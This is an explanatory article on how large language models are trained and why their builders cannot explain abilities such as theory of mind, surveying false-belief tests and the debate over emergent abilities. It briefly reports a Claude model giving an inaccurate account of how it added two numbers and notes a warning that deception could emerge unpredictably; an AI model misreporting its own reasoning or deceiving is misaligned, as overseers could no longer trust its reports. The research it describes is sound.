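# Why the builders of large language models often cannot explain how abilities such as social inference arise

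## What needs explaining: a model trained to predict text that also infers what people think

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Builders start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers rather than writing rules for it. They feed it an enormous amount of text and run a procedure that changes the numbers a little at a time to improve the network's predictions. The resulting models can do arithmetic, write software, translate between languages, and answer questions about what the characters in a story believe, want or know.

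Social inference is working out what a person believes, wants, feels or intends from their words and actions. Psychologists call the underlying capacity theory of mind, which means attributing mental states to others and using them to predict behaviour. The companies that build large language models did not design this ability into them and cannot fully explain why it appeared. The same is true of most of what the models do, but social inference is an unusually good case to study because psychologists already had decades of tests for it, and because researchers disagree about almost every part of the explanation, including whether the models have the ability at all.

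### How developers make a language model

A model works on tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Most common English words are a single token, while rarer ones break into pieces that need not mean anything. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Sizes range from under a billion to many trillions, according to the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. A person reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 95,000 years to read that much. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and examine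 its parameters.

The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, is a guessing game. At each position in a text the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up which token came next in the actual text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text is its own answer key. One number, the loss, measures how badly the network did. For a passage of T tokens, Jurafsky and Martin define it as the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token:

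L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

Here wₜ₊₁ is the token that actually came next, and w₁ to wₜ are the tokens before it. If the network gave the right token a probability of 1, the logarithm is zero and so is the loss. As that probability falls towards zero, the loss grows without limit. The probabilities of the wrong tokens do not appear in the formula. They affect the loss only because all the probabilities must add up to 1, so giving more probability to wrong tokens leaves less for the right one.

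A method called backpropagation then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter in the network would lower the loss. The program makes all these small changes at once and moves on to the next batch of text. During training, the network always predicts from the true preceding text, even when its earlier predictions were wrong.

A network that can predict text can also write it. A program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The same process can answer questions. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a well-trained model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin".

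After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet a very useful assistant. In post-training, developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, still using next-token prediction. They then use pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and adjust the parameters to make responses like the preferred one more likely. Many now also give the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or logic problems, and reward it for getting them right. Throughout, developers supply examples and judgments of responses without specifying how the model should produce them.

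The builders do choose the shape of the network. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original design), and passes it through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer takes in the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Every token position therefore has a running vector, called the residual stream, that the layers build up step by step.

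Feedforward networks and attention heads do the adding. A feedforward network works on one position at a time, while an attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. Only attention moves information between positions. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," the word "it" refers to the chicken. If "tired" is replaced with "wide," "it" refers to the road. A network that processed each word in isolation could not make either connection.

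An attention head computes a vector called the query from the current token's running vector. It also computes a key and a value from the running vector of each token so far, including the current one. To score each token, it multiplies the query by that token's key, number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the query. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. Training sets the parameters in the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, so a builder chooses how many heads a layer has but not which tokens each head will give the most weight.

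After the last layer, a matrix turns the final running vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. They vary with the input text, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

### The false-belief task

The standard test of theory of mind came out of research that began with apes. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists answered no and dropped the question for some time. But the question led psychologists to ask when children acquire a theory of mind.

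A test of whether children infer beliefs must be one they cannot pass merely by knowing the facts. Bloom and German (2000) explain the difficulty, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others had raised. Suppose a child knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees someone searching for food. The child may correctly predict that the person will look in the basket just from knowing where the chocolate is, without considering what the person believes. The two ways of predicting give different answers only if the person is wrong about where the chocolate is.

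*Beliefs about beliefs* (Wimmer and Perner, 1983) introduced a test of whether children aged three to nine can infer what another person thinks. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) gives the story roughly as follows. Maxi and his mother put chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother takes it out, eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. The question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

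Each child saw two such scenes and had to point to the place where the character would search. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place both times, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. When the four- to six-year-olds answered incorrectly, they had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetting explains little of their errors.

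Wimmer and Perner then made the problem harder. The character now wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Because he was mistaken about its location, he would unintentionally send the rival to the right place and the friend to the wrong one. Children who had understood the false belief got both cases right 85% of the time, regardless of age. This suggests they had not merely learned a trick for answering the first question.

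Researchers can test a language model on such stories without conversing with it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models a story up to the point where the location should come, compared the probabilities of the two locations, and counted the likelier one as the model's answer. Their test has 12 stories in 16 versions each, 192 in all. In half of the versions, the character is present when the object moves, so a model that always picked the old location would fail those. The versions also differ in which location they mention first and which they mention last. In an earlier study, people who took the same test answered 83% of the false-belief versions correctly.

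Some language models do well on tests like this. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. Kosinski had suggested that the ability emerged spontaneously. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

### What the loss measures in a story about Sally

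The best-known version of the task, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 1985, uses two dolls named Sally and Anne. Suppose that something like it turns up in the training text:

*Sally puts her marble in the basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally comes back and looks for her marble in the basket*

The last word depends on what Sally believes. The marble is in the box, but she did not see it move. Imagine the same network at three moments in its training, with invented probabilities for that last word and the loss at that one position, using natural logarithms:

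| Moment in training | Probability of "basket" | Probability of "box" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.91 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Late | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Early in training, the network spreads its probabilities over thousands of words. Midway through, it favours the place where the marble really is, which is the mistake the youngest children make. Late in training, it favours the place where Sally thinks the marble is, and the loss is low.

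In the middle row, the first step of the correction raises the score of the right word, "basket", in proportion to 1 minus its probability, which is 0.80 here. It lowers the score of each wrong word in proportion to that word's own probability, which is 0.70 for "box". Backpropagation then carries these corrections back through the layers. They make "basket" more likely at this point in the text and "box" less likely, but nothing in them concerns Sally, what she saw, or the fact that this is a story about a mistake.

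Suppose two networks both give "basket" a probability of 0.80, so both have a loss of 0.22. One tracks who was in the room and uses that to predict where Sally will look. The other relies on a pattern in the wording, such as that stories in which a character leaves and comes back tend to end with the first place mentioned. A builder who has only the loss on this story cannot tell which network they have, because many internal solutions can fit the same training goal.

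Other stories could distinguish a network that tracks who saw what from one that relies on wording. If Sally watches Anne through the window, only the first should switch to "box". But the difference will show in the loss only if the training text contains enough passages like that, and a builder would have to know to look for them. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the story about Sally has 37 tokens. Going from the middle row of the table to the late one lowers the loss at the last token by 1.39, but lowers the average over the story by less than 0.04. Averaged over a batch of a million tokens, the improvement is too small to see, so a network could gain or lose the whole ability without any visible change in the loss curve that its builders watch during training.

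### What the builders know and what they do not

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He compares training a model to growing a plant. The grower chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact form. Similarly, a company chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model develop from those.

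Amodei was arguing for more research on interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally and how that produces its behaviour. Anthropic has put money into that field, so he had a reason to make the gap look wide. But its competitor OpenAI describes the position in much the same terms in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Axios reported in 2025 that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had told a summit in Geneva the year before that interpretability was certainly not solved.

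Little had changed more than a year later, in September 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that nobody writes these systems line by line and that every leading lab now has a team trying to find out what its own AI is doing. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety outside the labs, at Redwood Research, said that "you're sort of growing it" and that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than they are with ordinary software.

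Despite these statements, the builders of a model know its architecture completely, since they wrote the code. They also have the value of every parameter, the training procedure and the training data, although no one could read all of the data. They can record every activation while the model processes the story about Sally, and work out by arithmetic why "basket" received 0.80 and not 0.79. Outsiders have the same access to the parameters and activations of an open-weight model, but not to those of a closed model, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the details of how companies train such models are not public. Secrecy therefore explains some of the gaps in public knowledge, but not the gaps in the builders' own knowledge.

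The builders lack a description of those billions of multiplications that explains what the model is doing with the story. Keller and Eisenmann describe the difficulty using the ideas of David Marr, a neuroscientist who held that fully understanding an information-processing system takes three levels of analysis: the problem the system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries the procedure out. Nobody manages to predict from a language model's goal, data and architecture which abilities it will have, even though all three levels seem easy to describe. The problem is next-token prediction, the procedure is apparently a published series of matrix multiplications, and the machinery is ordinary computer hardware. But the matrix multiplications are the same whether the model is doing a sum or working out what Sally believes, so they cannot by themselves be the procedure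 for either.

Researchers have found part of the missing description for addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the model combined the two to get 95. Nobody had designed this method, and it differed from the two that the company's researchers had considered, which were memorising a large table of sums and carrying the one, as children learn to do in school. When asked how it got the answer, the model incorrectly described carrying the one.

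Anthropic's researchers wrote that their tools capture only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers can compare how a model adds numbers with a known correct method, but psychologists have not agreed on a correct method for working out what a mistaken person in a story believes.

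### Four questions in one

In this field, emergence usually means that a model has an ability that smaller or less trained models lacked. People who ask why an ability emerged may be asking any of four questions: whether the model really has it, what computation produces it, when and how the model learned it, or why this data and this training goal led to it. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. A complete diagram of the steps the late network takes to reach "basket" would not show in which week of training those steps formed. Copies of the network saved every hour during training would show the week, but not why predicting text produced those steps rather than others.

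Some interpretability researchers try to explain the computation by tracing the network's internal steps. They want to identify which attention heads carry the information that Sally was out of the room, and what the later layers do with it. Others also want to explain the computation, but they doubt that a list of components will ever explain a network this large, so they look for a higher level of description.

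Researchers who want to know when and how the model learned the ability study checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments in training. They hold that a finished network cannot be understood without these copies. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, from March 2024, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on secondment to OpenAI, said that even in hindsight it was not straightforward to say why certain capabilities had emerged when they did.

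Some explanations of why this data and this goal should lead to social inference focus on the human text itself. What people write depends partly on what they believe and want, so a network may predict their writing better by tracking their beliefs and desires.

All of these researchers assume that the model has an ability that needs explaining. Two groups of critics question that. One argues that the tests do not show social inference, because a model can pass them by other means, as the network that relies on wording did in the Sally example. The other accepts that models improve but argues that the sudden jumps, which made the word "emergence" seem apt, come from how researchers score the answers. If the first group is right, researchers who trace how a model arrives at "basket" may be explaining its reliance on wording and calling it theory of mind.

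## The view that the tests do not show the ability

Critics who doubt that language models infer beliefs accept that the models pass many tests of this ability, but dispute what passing shows. The argument began in February 2023, when Kosinski reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that the newest models could solve false-belief tasks. He revised his tests twice that year after reviewers objected to them.

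### Forty tasks and 640 prompts

Kosinski gave 40 tasks to eleven models, from GPT-1 (2018) to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. In half of the tasks, someone moves an object while the main character is away, as in the story about Maxi. The other half involve a container with the wrong label. In one of these, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label without opening it. The model then had to complete two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and can see that it is full of something, and the right word is "popcorn". In the second, Sam phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of something, and the right word is "chocolate".

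A model could get both right by following a crude rule, such as assuming that characters in these stories are always mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three versions of every story in which the character has a true belief. In these versions, Sam looks inside before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones and tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. He then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four versions. That makes eight stories with two sentences each, or 16 prompts per task and 640 in total.

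A task counted as solved only if the model completed all 16 prompts correctly, so a model that followed the crude rule would solve none. A model that guessed at random between "popcorn" and "chocolate" would solve, on average, one task in 65,536. Even a model that got 90% of the prompts right, with its errors scattered at random, would solve only about 19% of the tasks.

| Model | Date | Tasks solved |
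|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters | 2018–2020 | 0% |
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | January 2022 | 5% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 75% |

The 20% scores are below the average for three-year-old children, and GPT-4's 75% is about the average for six-year-olds. However, psychologists usually score children less strictly. GPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks with labelled containers but only 60% of those in which an object moves.

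Adding the true-belief stories greatly lowered the older models' scores. GPT-3-davinci-003 went from solving 60% of the tasks to solving 20%. Much of its apparent success therefore came from something that also led it to attribute false beliefs to people who had true ones. GPT-4's score fell far less, from 95% on the original tasks to 75% after Kosinski had revised the stories and added the controls.

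Kosinski also gave GPT-4 some stories one sentence at a time. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. After that, GPT-4 stopped predicting that the cat would jump out of the basket, but it still predicted, with a probability near 100%, that John would look for the cat there. This is better evidence than a single right answer, because the two predictions diverged at the sentence where they should have.

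Strachan and colleagues (2024) then compared models with adults on several kinds of test. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman's (2025) review of the dispute, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. These scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the objections to them apply to any model given the same kind of test.

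### The transparent bag

The psychologist Tomer Ullman, who co-wrote that review, made his objection in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He changed the bag in Kosinski's popcorn story to transparent plastic, so anyone can see what is inside. The bag is still labelled "chocolate", and Sam still reads the label.

In the original story, Sam has only the label to go on, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. In the altered story she can see the popcorn, so the label should not affect what she believes. Yet GPT-3.5 and several other models that had answered the original correctly still answered "chocolate". The two stories share most of their words, including those saying that the label doesn't match the contents and that Sam reads the label, so a model that relies on wording will give the same answer to both.

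Shapira and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the posture of the person asking. They too found that models passed standard items and failed altered ones, and attributed the passes to shortcuts. Hu and colleagues describe how such a shortcut could work. In their example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

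Ullman wrote his alterations by hand, but Sclar and colleagues (2025) automated the process with ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories in which the characters' beliefs are hard to track. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly above chance on these stories, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). Further training on stories from the same program raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

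Kosinski objected that counterexamples of this kind do not show how often a model fails. Ullman had chosen two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief stories that GPT-3-davinci-003 got wrong, which is little evidence of how it would do on a fair sample. Stories found by a program that searches for difficult ones have the same limitation. But the critics do not need to show that failures are common. If a model really works out what Sam can see, it should still answer correctly when the bag is transparent, so a single well-chosen failure is some evidence that it got the original right in another way.

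### Matching people's answers or matching how they reach them

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having theory of mind". When someone watches what a person does and infers what that person believes, they go from an action, A, to a mental state, M, by some computation, f. A researcher can ask whether a model gives the same M as people do for the same A, or whether it gets from A to M by the same f.

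They illustrate the difference with multiplication. Suppose a program multiplies by looking up each pair of numbers in a table, and someone adds the right answer whenever a pair is missing. Over time the program answers more questions correctly, and a test that compares its answers with people's will show steady progress, even though it has never learned to multiply. The table is good enough if the only question is whether the program's answers match people's. But no score on questions already in the table can show whether the program uses the method that people use for long multiplication.

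On this view, the early findings are compatible. Kosinski and Strachan showed that GPT-4's answers matched people's on many standard stories. Ullman and Shapira used altered stories to argue that the models they tested reached their answers differently from people. A model can match people's answers and still reach them differently, just as a program that looks up products in a multiplication table can answer 7 × 8 but not 7 × 8,003.

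Hu and colleagues would prefer tests of the computation behind a model's answers, but nobody knows exactly what computation people use. On the classic account, people have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and use it to infer beliefs from actions. Others think that people simulate the other person's decision with their own minds, or judge mental states directly from visible features of behaviour. A researcher has to choose among these accounts before testing whether a model does what people do.

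De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, follow Alan Turing in rejecting the distinction between having a skill and acting as if one had it. Ullman's results still count as evidence against the skill on this view, because a model that gets the transparent bag wrong does not act as if it had the skill. It seems sensible for both sides to require at least that a model, however it computes its answers, keep answering correctly when a story changes in ways that affect what the character knows.

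### Saying what someone believes and acting on it

Most of these tests consist of questions about a character in a story. In ordinary life, people seldom have to answer such questions and instead use what they think others believe to decide what to say or do. Riemer and colleagues (2024) use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to state or predict another's mental state, and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt one's behaviour to it.

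Their example is a game of rock, paper, scissors against someone who only ever plays rock. A person who notices this will predict rock and play paper, but a model may predict rock and then play scissors. Akata and colleagues (2025) found something close to this with GPT-4 in a game where two players do best by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. People tend to settle into taking turns. GPT-4 could predict that the other player would alternate, but the prediction had no effect on its choices, and it kept choosing its own favourite every round. It coordinated much better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

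Van Duijn and colleagues note that people do not usually show this split. If it is common in models, passing the false-belief task shows less about a model than about a child. A child who points to the right cupboard can probably also use what Maxi believes to help or trick him, but researchers have to test a model for that separately.

### Failures that may have nothing to do with beliefs

A model can fail an altered story for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind. Kosinski pointed out that inferring what Sam believes in the transparent-bag story depends partly on knowing a physical fact, that people can see through transparent plastic. He compares this with an intelligence test that poor children failed because one item depended on knowing what a regatta is. Developmental psychologists have had the same argument about toddlers for decades, and some found signs of theory of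 mind at younger ages once they made the tasks less demanding in other ways.

The critics also tended to assume that any adult would get the altered stories right. Hu and colleagues report that when Strachan and colleagues tested adults, the adults, like the models, did worse on the altered stories than on the originals. The adults still did much better than the models, so the result weakens the objection without removing it. People also make mistakes on the standard stories, as they did on the test that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used.

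A story's wording can also mislead. A child watching a puppet show chooses what to pay attention to, but in a written story the narrator has already chosen, and readers assume the narrator had a reason. Hu and colleagues imagine adding to the transparent bag story that Sam cannot smell or taste what is inside. This is trivially true, but it might lead a reader to think that Sam has to rely on the label. In one of Shapira's items, a hard drive has the wrong label and the narrator calls this confusing, which is already a judgement about how someone might interpret it.

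The most direct reply comes from tests of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini on new stories based on each of Ullman's alterations, because the originals could by then have been in the training data. Nearly every model failed on two of the alterations. On the ten questions about the others, Claude scored 100% when it reasoned first and 70% when it did not. GPT-5 scored 85%, and R1 and Grok scored 90% each.

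One of the mistakes Claude made without reasoning was about a story in which Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes "nike shoes" on it and reads the label. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model could already solve the problem but did not do so reliably, and that reasoning makes it more reliable without adding a new ability. That is plausible, although being asked "why?" can also be a hint that the first answer was wrong. They also could not compare Claude with the model before post-training, because Anthropic does not make that version available.

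In one of the two alterations that still caused trouble, the object moves between transparent containers, and in the other, it lies on top of things instead of inside them. In an example of the second, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see where the flower is as soon as he comes home, but Claude called this a classic false-belief task in its reasoning and concluded that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the problem is hard because it requires picturing the room, which people do so easily that they forget they are doing it. A sceptic would say that Claude recognised a familiar kind of story and gave the familiar answer. Both explanations fit this mistake, but the sceptic's is weaker at explaining why Claude got the ten other questions right, since they also looked like familiar stories.

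More reasoning does not always help. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Kim and colleagues (2025) obtained with a reworded set of Sally-and-Anne questions. With little reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly answered 62.5% of the questions about false beliefs and 65.5% of those about true beliefs. With a lot of reasoning, it correctly answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones. That is roughly what one would expect from a model that answered as if characters in such stories were always wrong, which is the rule that Kosinski's controls were meant to catch. OpenAI's larger o1 did not get worse with more reasoning, but it too was far better on false beliefs than on true ones. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy tended to fall as models reasoned for longer, and recovered when the researchers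 limited the length.

Reasoning models have correctly answered many of Ullman's original examples, but some still do badly when no character in the story has a false belief. We can therefore learn little about these models from their false-belief scores alone.

### How leading models did in 2026

Several groups published larger or more demanding tests in 2026. In January, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) published the broadest, *CogToM*, which has 8,513 questions in 46 kinds of task. They gave it to 22 models, which had to choose one of four answers without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80% overall, while the Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%. Most models got most questions of the kinds found in older tests right, so those questions had become too easy to separate the best models.

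The exception was questions about what another person can perceive from where they are. Median accuracy on these was about 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so many models were probably drawn to a particular wrong answer. This fits what de Haan and colleagues found with the flower. It also supports the reply that some failures on altered stories are failures to reason about space and sight, although working out what someone can see is part of working out what they believe.

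In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) tested more than final answers. They had models read 895 short stories and list what each character believed, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. They scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of a model's statements that were right with the share of the expected statements that it found. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions about these stories correctly, and its lists had an F1 of 61.6 out of 100. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowing about an event that happened in the character's absence.

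The figure of 61.6 is rough because it depends on which model does the judging. GPT-5 judged whether a model's statements matched lists of expected beliefs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers used a Llama model as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The rankings are better evidence. Gemma 3 27B, a small open-weight model from Google, came second at listing beliefs but last of nine at answering questions, which would be unlikely if both tasks were good measures of the same ability.

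In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether two copies of a model could use what they knew about each other to coordinate. The copies play people with particular professions, say a nurse and a baker. Both see the same four words: one that suits the nurse, one that suits the baker, one loosely connected with both, and a common word connected with neither. They win if they pick the same word, but they cannot communicate.

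The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other. If each knows the other's profession, they should pick the word that suits them both. If only the nurse knows the other player's profession, the nurse should pick the baker's word, since the baker can't know the nurse's profession. If neither knows, both should pick the neutral word. The prompt tells both players which situation they are in.

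Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. When only one player knew the other's profession, the other models mostly made that choice in 20% to 30% of games. They usually failed because the player who knew more ignored the fact that the other knew less. When neither player knew anything about the other, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

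This is good evidence that a leading model can keep track of who knows what in a game it is unlikely to have met in training. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only leading model in the test. The other 13 were smaller or cheaper, and the open-weight ones among them had at most 31 billion parameters. Gemini had also written the word lists, so the intended connections between words and professions may have been easier for it to identify than for the others.

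The starkest results on acting come from *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test from May in which models control characters in a simulated house. Each character has access to only some rooms, holds some private information and can send only a few messages. A task might be to put an object on a particular cabinet when only one character knows which cabinet. The researchers kept only tasks that models could complete when every character had all the information, so that a failure would point to a problem with sharing knowledge. At the end, they also asked each character what another character knew.

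The table gives the average success rate over three attempts. Some runs by the last three models were incomplete, and the researchers counted the missing attempts as failures.

| Model | Standard tasks: acted correctly | Standard tasks: answered correctly | Hard tasks: acted correctly | Hard tasks: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
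| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

No model completed any hard task in all three attempts, though the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, a character knew which cabinet the others needed but told them only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one.

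They conclude that models can often say what their partners know but cannot reliably use it. Their figures for the standard tasks do not support this, since both Gemini models acted correctly more often than they answered correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The researchers generated the hard tasks with a program that worked mostly from examples where models had failed to act correctly, which partly explains the low scores for acting on that set. The gap between saying and doing is real on some tasks, but its size depends heavily on which tasks a researcher chooses.

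A study from August suggests the opposite. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play two games against computer opponents. One was rock, paper, scissors, with letters in place of the words, and its opponents reasoned to different depths about the player's next move. GPT-5 adapted to the different opponents and did better than the people.

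In the other game, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tried to anticipate how the player would respond to it. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from what people earned. GPT-4.1 earned only 18.5, but earned 27.8 when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own. Stating a prediction first had also made GPT-4 play much better in the earlier coordination game. GPT-5 reasons before answering anyway and did not need the instruction.

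These games have two or three possible moves, and the player learns the result after every round. In the simulated house, a character has to decide whom to tell, what to tell them and when, with few chances to correct a mistake. That difference may explain why GPT-5 could match people at the games while GPT-5.4, a later model, did so badly in the house. By the autumn of 2026 newer models had overtaken all of these models and may well score higher.

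### Which ability needs explaining

The date when social inference appeared in language models depends on which of these tests is used. GPT-4 reached the level of a six-year-old on Kosinski's test in 2023. None of the models that de Haan and colleagues reported on in January 2026 succeeded on the story about the flower. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinates almost perfectly when at least one player knows about the other, but often fails when neither does. Researchers have not agreed on what would count as the ability, so there is no single date to look for in the training records.

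The same problem affects the search for a mechanism. Even a complete explanation of why a model says "basket" explains something narrower than belief inference if the model gives the same kind of answer about a flower in plain view. If the model answers correctly but never tells its partner which cabinet to use, the components that produce its answers may have little to do with how it treats other people's knowledge when it acts. Hu and colleagues expect that as long as the definition of theory of mind keeps shifting, the answer to whether language models have it will change with every new model.

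More tests alone will not settle whether a model has an ability such as social inference. Researchers would have to agree in advance on which changes to a story a model must handle, whether it must act on its answers as well as give them, and whether it must reach them as people do. Until they agree, the builders' difficulty in explaining the ability is partly a measurement problem, which access to the model's parameters cannot solve.

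## The view that sudden jumps come from how abilities are measured

How researchers score a test can also affect when an ability seems to appear. On Kosinski's false-belief tasks, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 5% to 75% in about a year and a half. Researchers had already seen similar jumps in arithmetic and many other subjects. Some critics argue that the scoring made these improvements look sudden.

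### Abilities that only the larger models had

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of these cases, which they call emergent abilities. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

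Developers use small models to predict what an expensive large one will do. This works well for the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. It fails for an ability that stays at chance in every small model, because those results don't show at what size the ability will start to improve. Wei and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour, such as inadvertent deception, could appear in the same way.

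They also describe a case in which developers guessed wrong. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training goal might be the cause. Google then scored well above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general kind, just by increasing its size from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion.

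The size at which an ability appears varies between models. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 tests that the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed, possibly because Google trained it on better data.

### How a score can turn steady progress into a jump

The main reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose the answer to a problem is L tokens long, and a researcher gives the model a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent of each other, then:

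P(exact answer) = p^L

Here is what happens with ten tokens as p rises in equal steps:

| Probability of getting each token right | Exact answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of exact answers rises by about one percentage point, then nine, then 49. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden, because with only 100 questions, the model in the first row would usually score zero.

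Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden, even though each answer is a single choice. If there are two options and the probability of the right one rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the model's answer changes from wrong to right. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, only improves from 0.36 to 0.16. Scores on false-belief questions can jump in the same way when researchers count the likelier of two locations as the model's answer.

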